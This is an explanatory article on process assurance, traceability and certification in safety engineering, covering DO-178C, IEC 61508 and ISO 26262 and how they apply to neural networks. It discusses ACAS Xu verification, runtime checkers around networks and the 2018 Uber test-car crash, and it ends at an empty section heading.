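# Process assurance and certification of AI systems

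## What process assurance, traceability and certification mean

Process assurance is the evidence that people developed and operated a system as planned. It covers whether a competent person reviewed the design, whether the promised tests took place, and whether the version that passed them is the one now in use. The practice developed in safety engineering and is most advanced in civil aviation, where a manufacturer must satisfy a public authority before an aircraft may carry passengers. Process assurance depends on traceability, the ability to follow recorded links in both directions between requirements, data, code, models, tests, decisions and the people responsible. Certification is a formal statement by an authority or independent body that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements.

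Aviation uses the term "process assurance" more narrowly. Its main guidelines for developing aircraft systems are published as ARP4754B in the United States and ED-79B in Europe, with equivalent content. According to *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), a memorandum from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, the guidelines define process assurance as the activities that ensure a project maintains and follows its development assurance. Development assurance is broader and includes all the planned steps that give adequate confidence that engineers have found and corrected their mistakes. O'Reilly's *Process Assurance*, from a handbook on airborne electronic hardware, describes the daily work as inspecting the hardware against its drawings and auditing the project's artefacts (the plans, specifications, test reports and other identified items that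 development produces) to check that the team followed its processes.

Product evidence concerns the finished product, and process evidence concerns how it was made. A pressure test on a boiler is product evidence, while the welder's qualification and the log of who welded which seam are process evidence. DO-178C, the guidance that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, mixes the two. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Holloway and Graydon (2018) rewrote DO-178C as an explicit argument and found that its objectives separate rather cleanly into two arguments. The main argument contains two claims about the product: that the software requirements properly refine those of the wider system, and that the executable code satisfies the software requirements. Planning, configuration management (control over versions), quality assurance and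 checks on the testing itself mostly belong to the second argument, which gives reasons for confidence in the first. On this reading, process evidence gives grounds for believing the product evidence, rather than directly showing that the software is safe. For example, a test report is weak evidence if nobody can tell which version the tester ran.

### Why testing is not enough

Safety engineers can't measure how often the most critical systems fail, which is presumably part of why they care about process. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected length of a test that runs n copies until r of them have failed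 is that mean time multiplied by r/n. With one copy and one failure, that is about 1.14 million years. Ten copies reduce it to 114,000 years and ten thousand copies to 114 years, but a single failure would give only a very weak estimate of the failure rate.

Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement is of limited help. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running at normal speed. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

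Butler and Finelli's result holds for extreme targets and fast systems, and it is easy to apply too broadly. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that a developer who merely follows a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli's own arithmetic allows for such cases. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system received only one input a day, and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, the million-year test would take about sixteen months.

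When authorities cannot fully measure how safe a product is, they also judge how its maker developed it. SAE International's *AIR7209 Development Assurance Principles for Aerospace Vehicles and Systems* (2022) includes products that "cannot be fully analyzed or tested" among those that need a formal process. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway grant that aviation software has a good safety record, but write that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what that would mean. Process evidence therefore rests on engineering judgement and a good record, and nobody has a sound way to convert it into a failure rate.

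### A valve, traced forwards and backwards

In an invented example, a pump feeds a vessel that can withstand 10 bar, and a small computer can shut the feed valve. The computer follows the rule "close the valve when pressure exceeds 8 bar". This rule belongs to functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, including when something fails. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety.

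The trace begins with hazard analysis, before anyone considers software. In the draft of the standard that the ILO Encyclopaedia describes, the overall design comes next, including layers of protection such as mechanical relief valves, followed by the target for the electronic system. Suppose the ordinary controls let the pressure in a vessel rise too high once in ten years, and the relief valve fails to open one time in a hundred. Without an electronic shut-off, the vessel would burst about once in 1,000 years. If the owner will tolerate one burst in 200,000 years, the shut-off may fail at most once in 200 demands, which puts it in SIL 2, the second of the standard's four safety integrity levels.

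| Link | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Hazard H-3 | The vessel bursts because the feed keeps running |
| Safety requirement SR-7 | Close the feed valve within 2 seconds when pressure exceeds 8 bar; SIL 2 |
| Software requirement SW-21 | Read the sensor every 100 milliseconds; command closure if the reading is above 8.0 bar |
| Code | File shutoff.c, line 214: `if (p_bar > 8.0) close_valve();` |
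| Test T-58 | Valve stays open at 7.9 and 8.0 bar; closes within 2 seconds at 8.1 bar |
| Review R-12 | Name of the reviewer, who did not write line 214; date; findings and their resolution |
| Release 4.2 | Exact source files, compiler version, test results, name of the approver |

An engineer notices that a broken sensor cable reads as zero pressure, so line 214 would never run. She adds SW-22, which requires the software to treat a missing reading as high pressure and close the valve. Because no higher-level requirement called for this, SW-22 is a derived requirement under ED-79B. Derived requirements have to go back to the people who did the safety analysis. In this case, closing the valve on a false alarm might cut off the supply to something downstream.

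An auditor can also trace backwards, starting from lines of code in release 4.2, the version in the plant. Line 214 leads to SW-21, SR-7 and H-3. Line 230, which keeps the valve open while a maintenance flag is set, traces to no requirement. Either somebody forgot to write down a requirement or the line should not be there. The forward trace would have missed it, since every requirement had its code and its test. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), the principle behind DO-178 is that developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. EASA considers two-way tracing always necessary for systems under ED-79B in the top three of aviation's five grades. The first edition of the standard, from 1996, did not require it.

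The links are unreliable if versions are poorly controlled. Holloway and Graydon explain that unlabelled items would cast doubt on the validity of the evidence. They also explain that without a record of the development environment, nobody could recreate the released program exactly, because two versions of a compiler may turn the same source into slightly different code.

Tracing would not catch a wrong number. If the safe limit were actually 6 bar, every link above would still hold, but the vessel could burst. Holloway and Graydon make the same point about DO-178C, which takes its requirements from a separate safety assessment and then ensures that the software implements them correctly. If those requirements are bad, the software will still implement them faithfully.

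Ashmore's argument is also strong in the valve's case. If the function failed once in 200 demands, the chance of 600 successful demands in a row would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test rig could run 600 closures in a few days. The result would still hold only if the test demands resembled real ones and the tested version was release 4.2.

### Integrity levels

An integrity level is a grade that sets how rigorous the evidence must be, according to the harm a failure could do. IEC 61508 ties its grades to numerical measures of failure. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* explains that the standard uses probability of failure on demand for functions that act only when called on, and probability of failure per hour for functions that run continuously. The valve acts only when called on, so the first measure applies.

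| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These figures suit parts that wear out or break, such as a sensor that sticks. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are there from the first day. IEC 61508 therefore uses the level for software mainly to select development and testing techniques, which it recommends more strongly as the level rises. ABB, which supplies such protection systems, says that showing a SIL has been met involves far more than calculation.

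Aviation's scale runs the other way, from A, the most demanding level, down to E. The safety assessment sets the level before software work begins, based on how bad the worst consequence of a failure would be. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for airborne software, counts the DO-178C objectives at each level as follows.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Target rate for that effect | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
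|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | None | 0 | 0 |

The failure rates apply to the failure condition of the aircraft system. DO-178C does not claim that software meeting 71 objectives will fail less than once in a billion hours, and Butler and Finelli's work makes it hard to see how it could. Higher levels require more scrutiny. At level D, developers test the program against its high-level requirements. Level C adds detailed requirements between those and the code, and tests that execute every statement. Level B adds tests that take every decision both ways. Level A adds tests showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the differences between levels A and B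 all concern confidence, and none adds a claim about the product. They also report that the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on the reasons for them, and least of all on why a given objective starts at a given level.

ARP4754B applies the same letters at a higher level, to the functions of the aircraft and its systems. This is needed partly because, according to EUROCAE's *ED-79B*, separate individuals, groups or organisations frequently develop parts of systems that depend heavily on one another. At this level, engineers must validate the requirements, establishing that they are correct and complete, and then verify that the implementation meets them. In the valve example, validation ought to catch that the 8 in the requirement should have been a 6.

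### Independence and competence

In DO-178C, independence means that a tool or someone other than the author does the checking. At level B, for instance, a second person has to confirm that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. According to DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B*, ARP4754B recommends independent validation of requirements at levels A and B, and independent verification of everything at level A and of safety requirements at level B. EASA is firmer and considers independence necessary at both levels and for process assurance itself.

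None of this requires an outside firm. O'Reilly's handbook notes that someone from the company's own quality department usually does process assurance, which satisfies the criterion. EASA separately expects reviews by people with no direct part in the project's development assurance, and these reviews also cover process assurance. IEC 61508 sets levels of independence for assessors, ranging from a separate person for the least demanding assessments to a separate organisation at SIL 4.

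The aviation documents cover competence in less detail. Neither DO-178C nor ARP4754B has an objective that sets a qualification for the engineer who writes or reviews a requirement, and EASA's memorandum refers only to review "by the appropriate people". Competence is addressed mostly through the approval of the company, since EU rules require a design organisation to have enough staff with enough experience. IEC 61508 explicitly requires the organisation to ensure that everyone with safety responsibilities is competent for them, and to document that competence. Review R-12 should therefore be traceable to a named reviewer and to a record of that person's training and experience.

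### What a certificate covers

A type certificate covers a product, such as a model of aeroplane. Holloway and Graydon describe a long-standing FAA practice of approving software only as part of a specific product. They think this may well be wise, because whether the evidence is adequate depends on details that exist only in an actual project. Authorities also authorise some equipment separately, before anyone installs it. When such equipment is installed on a large aeroplane, EASA does not automatically give the installer credit for process assurance. If the supplier did not demonstrate process assurance during the authorisation, the installer must do that work.

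Regulators more often recognise a method for a process than issue a certificate for it. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) accepts ARP4754A, the previous edition, as a way to establish a development assurance process, but the manufacturer must still show that its aircraft complies. In other industries, private bodies certify that a supplier's development process conforms to IEC 61508. The most familiar certificates are those issued to people, such as a pilot's licence or the certificate a functional-safety engineer receives after a course and an examination.

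ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, and correction routines through which it governs its work on AI. The standard's controls include recording where data came from and keeping event logs. An auditor who certifies a company against the standard has examined whether this system exists and functions. The certificate is evidence about how the company manages its AI work, and does not establish that any particular model is accurate or safe.

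### When behaviour comes from training

Suppose the valve computer gets a camera and a neural network, and a requirement similar to SR-7, "close the valve when a leak is visible". No line of code implements this requirement as line 214 implements SR-7. The code multiplies and adds numbers, and would do the same if the network were recognising cats. The network distinguishes leaks from reflections using its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can point to the weight that implements the requirement. Gariel and colleagues list five things that determine such a model's output if training and use are both deterministic: the training code, the starting weights, the training data, the code that runs the model and the input. The trace from the requirement now has to pass through data and training runs, and it ends in performance statistics instead of a line of code that a reviewer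 can read.

Those statistics hold only for stated conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as weather, light or road type. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use, as when a leak detector trained on summer images is first used in frost. A frozen model's weights do not change while it is in use. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) calls such a model static and treats a retrained version as a new model that replaces the old one. Gariel and colleagues rule out learning during use because the aircraft would then be flying with an unverified model.

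A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Holloway and Graydon take this definition from a British defence standard, which also requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". They leave those words out because a document can be a safety case and still be judged a bad one.

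## A neural network measured against the functional-safety standards

ISO 26262 is the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, a specialised version of IEC 61508. Its integrity levels, the ASILs, run from A, the least demanding, to D. Part 6 covers software and consists largely of tables of development techniques, each rated "highly recommended", "recommended" or neutral for each ASIL. A car maker with a trained pedestrian detector has to work through the same tables as a supplier of ordinary code.

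In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki examined the standard's 2011 edition to see which of its techniques suit machine learning. They counted 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to individual software units and the rest to the architecture that joins them. They assumed that the architecture would still be ordinary code, so they assessed only the 34 unit-level techniques and sorted them into three groups.

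| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Carries over unchanged | Testing values at the edges of the input range; injecting faults, for instance by randomly changing weights |
| Needs adapting | The walk-through, in which reviewers step through a design together |
| Does not apply (about 40%) | The ban on using one variable name for several purposes |

Many of the techniques that no longer apply are coding practices, and a trained model doesn't need rules about variable names. But those rules help people find mistakes, and the standard has no replacement for them that works on a trained model. Salay and colleagues also found that the highly recommended techniques that still apply are concentrated at the lower ASILs, where the risks are smaller.

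A simple count gives every row the same importance. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted a highly recommended method twice and asked how much of the standard's verification and testing survives when something is missing. (Their list has 83 methods. The extra eight are probably the coding guidelines, which number exactly eight.)

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
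|---|---|---|
| Readable design, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable design | 26% | 97% |

A neural-network pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable design, so it would presumably do worse than either row.

### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

The parent standard, IEC 61508, does mention AI. Part 3 of the 2010 edition rates "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" as "not recommended" for SIL 2, 3 and 4. *AI at work* (2021) notes that at SIL 1 the standard neither recommends it nor advises against it.

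*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets this row as advice against any AI from SIL 2 upwards, on the grounds that AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) take it to cover only AI that intervenes when the control system has broken down. The standard's own explanation describes AI that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance. The next row, which has the same rating, concerns dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. On this reading, the row does not apply to a network that detects leaks as part of the system's normal operation.

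The wording supports Braband and Schäbe's reading, but that reading helps developers less than one might hope, because the rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle than the single row that names AI. The rest of Part 3 still applies, and its techniques assume that somebody wrote down the software's behaviour. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) concludes that tables which select measures by SIL are insufficient for data-driven models.

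### No complete specification and no readable design

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify a component completely and then check each refinement against the previous step. Nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so developers give the neural network examples instead. Unlike the rule "close above 8 bar", which covers every possible pressure, a thousand labelled photographs cover only those cases and may include few of the rare, dangerous ones.

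Some traceability remains. The requirement "identify pedestrians" still links upwards to a hazard, and developers can write requirements for the training data and check the data against them. They can also write partial specifications. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest specifying that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall. This rule can reject some false detections, but it can't find a pedestrian the network has missed.

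The unreadable design mostly affects review. Inspectors can't find faulty logic by stepping through a network's weights, even when they understand the task it performs. Retraining on slightly different data can also produce a network that behaves similarly but has a very different internal structure, so an assessor can't easily reuse an earlier analysis. The problem is worst when one network does the whole job from camera image to steering command, because there are no separate parts to assess. Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard not encourage such designs.

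### Full coverage from one test

ISO 26262 requires testers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, both to judge whether the tests are complete and to show that the code does nothing unintended. The standard uses the same three measures as DO-178C, which cover statements, decisions and the conditions inside decisions.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) includes a network small enough to check by hand. The network has one input x, two hidden nodes and one output. One hidden node multiplies x by a weight of 1 and the other by a weight of −1, and each replaces a negative result with zero. This replacement is the ReLU function, max(0, z), which many networks use. The output is the sum of the two nodes' values.

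```
y = 0
for w in [1, -1]:
    z = w * x
    if z < 0:
        z = 0
    y = y + z
```

Suppose the output must equal the input, and a tester tries x = 0.5. In the first pass, z is 0.5 and the program skips the replacement. In the second pass, z is −0.5 and the program sets it to zero. The output is 0.5, as required. This one test runs every statement and takes the decision both ways. Because the decision contains a single condition, the test also satisfies the third measure, so coverage is 100% on all three.

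For x = −0.5, however, the output is also 0.5, because the network computes the absolute value of x. Katz and colleagues describe its output as always identical to its input, which is true only for inputs of zero or more. They go on to use only that range, so the error does not affect their example, but full code coverage would not have revealed it.

A larger network written this way has the same loop with more weights. Whether the network has 300 nodes or 300 million, any input that makes one node positive and another negative will satisfy all three measures.

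Researchers have proposed replacements such as neuron coverage, which measures the share of nodes that at least one test has activated. On the small network, x = 0.5 activates one node of two, so the tester would see a score of 50% and try a negative number. Neuron coverage is much weaker evidence in a larger network. A handful of tests might activate each of 300 nodes at least once, but those nodes have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, regard neural coverage as limited evidence about the safety of a whole system.

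### Errors that are neither hardware faults nor bugs

Functional-safety standards allow for random hardware failures but expect developers to find and remove software faults. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that every failed software test is serious at any ASIL, because developers can eliminate all errors on inputs they know about. A network that is right on 99.9% of its test images fails by that measure.

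A neural network's errors are hard to treat as bugs, since there is no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining to fix an error on one image may cause an error on another. They also differ from the failures of broken hardware, because a frozen network repeats the same mistake when given the same image, and so does a spare copy. ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262, covers such hazards, which arise without any malfunction.

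Braband and Schäbe propose giving the network part of the allowance for dangerous random failures. Suppose the valve with the leak-detecting camera is allowed to fail 5 times in 1,000 demands, and the hardware accounts for 2 of those failures. The network may then miss 3 leaks per 1,000. If it missed exactly that many on average, the chance of catching 1,000 leaks in a row would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean run of that length would be decent evidence that the network meets its limit. This test is practical at SIL 2. For SIL 4, Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, about 34,000 years for a single unit.

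The proposal seems right within its limits, but it shifts the difficulty to choosing the test cases. A worn relay's failure rate depends mostly on the relay, but a network's error rate also depends on its surroundings, so distribution shift can raise it. The errors also cluster. If the network misreads one video frame, it will probably misread the next, so a thousand frames provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests.

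### ACAS Xu, where proof worked

The strongest counterexample to this is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics. As an alternative, engineers trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the other aircraft's distance, bearing and relative heading, along with the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Each has 300 ReLU nodes across six hidden layers.

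Katz and colleagues built a program, Reluplex, that can prove statements about such a network for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody tests. It searches for a counterexample. To prove that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead, the user asks Reluplex to find an input in which the aircraft is straight ahead and the network gives that advice. If no such input exists, the property holds.

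The weighted sums in a network are linear equations, which the standard simplex method solves efficiently. But each ReLU can be on or off, and trying every combination would mean solving up to 2³⁰⁰ separate problems. Reluplex starts with values that may break some of the ReLU rules and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a node into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five repairs have failed to settle it. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each node can take, which often shows that a node can only be on or only be off. Splitting about 10% of the nodes was often enough.

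| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (the lowest score is the best advice) | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
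| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slower aircraft. It failed on 35 networks, but the engineers decided this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The proof tool had revealed that the requirement itself was doubtful, which tracing alone would have missed.

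These results apply to an early prototype of the networks. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its proofs were not guaranteed to be correct. The properties also concern the advice the networks give, and nobody had shown that following it would prevent a collision. Even so, the results are much stronger evidence than test statistics. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't exclude an error between two simulated points.

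The problem suited the method unusually well. The five inputs had physical meanings, so an engineer could write "near and approaching from the left" as a few inequalities and compare the network's answer with the lookup table. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and no one can write "contains a pedestrian" as inequalities over them. Engineers can still try to prove that small changes to an image don't alter the network's answer. Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct.

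Gariel and colleagues described the same two barriers in 2023, scale and specification, and thought newer methods showed promise on scale. They also mentioned a vision network that other researchers had fully verified, but that verification needed a complete model of the world and of how the camera forms an image, which Gariel and colleagues considered impractical for detecting aircraft. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the technique to convolutional networks, the usual type for images, and still cites ACAS Xu as evidence that it could work on real systems. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported severe problems of scale and specification when engineers apply formal verification directly to large foundation models. They advised using proof on smaller parts whose correct behaviour someone can state. Faster tools help with scale, and I expect them to keep improving, but they don't solve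 the specification problem.

### New standards for AI in safety functions

One obvious fix is to write new tables. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* considers adding development steps for a particular kind of AI, with measures for each SIL that are as effective as the conventional ones. It would be hard to show that they are equally effective, because nobody can convert the conventional measures into a failure rate either.

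The standards bodies have started by sorting the technology. In the technical report TR 5469, ISO/IEC (2024) distinguish AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The report gives guidance and sets no requirements. Its technology classes describe how well existing methods cope. Developers can handle class I with existing functional-safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and for class III nobody has identified methods that would be enough. Its usage levels describe how much influence the AI has:

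| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety-related system in operation |
| B | A tool used while developing such a system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly, for instance by triggering it more often |
| D | Separate enough to have no effect on it |

The ACAS Xu networks would probably belong in class II. A pedestrian detector is harder to place because its class depends on whether an assessor accepts statistical evidence as enough.

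A successor, TS 22440, turns the guidance into requirements. According to DIN, the German standards body, Part 1 covers the same three uses and works alongside the existing functional-safety standards. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period in April 2026.

The third edition of IEC 61508 relies on this work. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the British draft of Part 1, applies directly to class I algorithms and, in combination with TS 22440, to class II algorithms. It mentions class III algorithms only in connection with the hardware that runs them. The vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and IEC had registered the final text of Part 3, on software, in June. The new edition therefore replaces a row about fault correction with a route for some networks, but that route depends on a companion document whose examples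 were unfinished that spring.

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) describes as the automotive specification for AI assurance. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with a safety lifecycle for AI components and their datasets. Salay and Czarnecki had proposed a similar addition in 2018. In their proposal, developers would justify using machine learning, choose the most interpretable model that can do the job, and check that the network passed each test for the right reason.

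### A conventional checker around the network

Another approach treats the network as untrusted and limits what it can do. In a safety envelope, a conventional program enforces the safety requirement and the network chooses freely within the permitted range. In the related Simplex design, a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified component when the network's output looks unsafe or unreliable. Engineers can then apply the old standards in full to the program or monitor that checks the network, and the network's errors reduce performance rather than safety.

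The pressure rule in line 214 can stay in place beside the leak-detecting camera, so the valve will close above 8 bar whatever the network does. But the rule protects only against high pressure. If a pipe leaks at 5 bar, closing the valve still depends on the network.

For the pedestrian detector, Salay and Czarnecki suggest requiring the car to avoid every object, whether or not it is a pedestrian, which is stricter but easier to specify. A programmed object detector would enforce this while the network refined the driving. The programmed detector would then need perception too. Radar and lidar help by measuring distance directly, but they also pick up steam, plastic bags and signs above the road. A car that braked for all of them would endanger the traffic behind it. A filter that removed them would have to recognise what is harmless, and nobody can fully specify that either.

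Their Simplex example has a similar weakness. When the network has low confidence, a fallback rule classifies any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. The fallback never triggers when the network is wrong but has high confidence, and Salay and Czarnecki warn that one common measure of confidence becomes less reliable on rare inputs. The rule also works only if something has detected the object and measured its height.

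A second network could check the first, but the gain depends on how independently the two fail. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same one about once in a million. If a shared cause such as fog accounts for a tenth of each network's misses, both miss the same pedestrian at least once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Zheng and colleagues, who favour the Simplex design, accept that perception errors carry over into any explicit description of the scene that a checker uses. They want perception components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, which is sensible but requires the components to detect those failures.

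Checkers are therefore most convincing where a simple sensor measures the hazard itself and a safe fallback exists. A pressure vessel meets both conditions, while a car in city traffic meets them only in part.

### From safety concerns to checkable requirements on a driverless train

When a system can't avoid relying on a neural network for perception, its developers have to argue that the network itself is safe. The German research project safe.trAIn is preparing a safety case for a driverless regional train. One component is a track detector, a network that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) use this detector to show how engineers can turn a vague concern into something an assessor can check.

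They start from a published list of known weaknesses of AI and keep those relevant to the train. They break each one down into goals, and each goal into requirements with a yes-or-no answer. Three concerns produced eight goals and ten requirements, including these:

| Concern | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | The people who label images have passed a test on the labelling guideline |
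| Inaccurate labels | A human inspector has reviewed more than x% of the labels |
| Inaccurate labels | Training on deliberately corrupted labels changes performance by no more than ε |
| Synthetic data | Performance on real and synthetic images differs by no more than ε |
| Synthetic data | Real and synthetic images produce similar patterns of activity inside the network |
| Lack of robustness | Performance stays above a set limit in each listed condition, such as bad weather or dust on the lens |
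| Lack of robustness | Experts have approved a written argument that deliberate attacks on the images are not a relevant risk |

The labelling guideline shows why process evidence matters. Without one, one annotator might mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track bed, and a network trained on both would learn from contradictory labels. To meet the requirement on corrupted labels, engineers train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on deliberately corrupted ones, then compare the two on clean test images. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the result applies to the network in the train only if its training setup was the same.

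Each row of the full table also records the stage of development and the method that supplies the evidence. An auditor can trace a concern to its test, or a test back to the concern behind it. This restores some of the two-way tracing that is lost with a neural network, using concerns and datasets in place of lines of code.

Schnitzer and colleagues, however, leave x, ε and the performance limits as symbols for a team of safety, AI and railway experts to fill in, and they report no measured results. Their performance measure is overlap, the area that both the network and the label mark as track divided by the area that either marks. If the label has 1,000 track pixels and the network misses only the 50 farthest away, the score is still 0.95. But those 50 pixels could show the only stretch of track far enough ahead for the train to stop before reaching it. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge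 that it may be unclear how such a score affects the safety of the whole system, and they offer no general method for setting the limit.

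## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: a situation the system was not built for

A self-driving car can detect an obstacle in time and still hit it if the software predicts the wrong path for it. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, was driving itself with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame.

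### The last 5.6 seconds

The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a laser-based lidar unit. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (where it had been) and a goal based on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects classed as "other" got no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

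Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history and started again as if the object were new.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
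| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane; steering around it is no longer possible |

She was walking across the road, but none of these predictions had her crossing it. The lost history was only part of the reason. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had a little history, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified her as one.

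The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or braking that increased by more than 5 m/s² per second. It had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise make the car manoeuvre violently. After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within the same limits. It could not, so it sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually, 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph.

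The braking limits probably mattered more than the one-second delay. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet away when the emergency began. Under Uber's limits, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, longer than the time left, so braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 30 to 35 mph. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it would have stopped from 43 mph in about 68 feet, ignoring the brakes' response time.

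### The safeguards around the software

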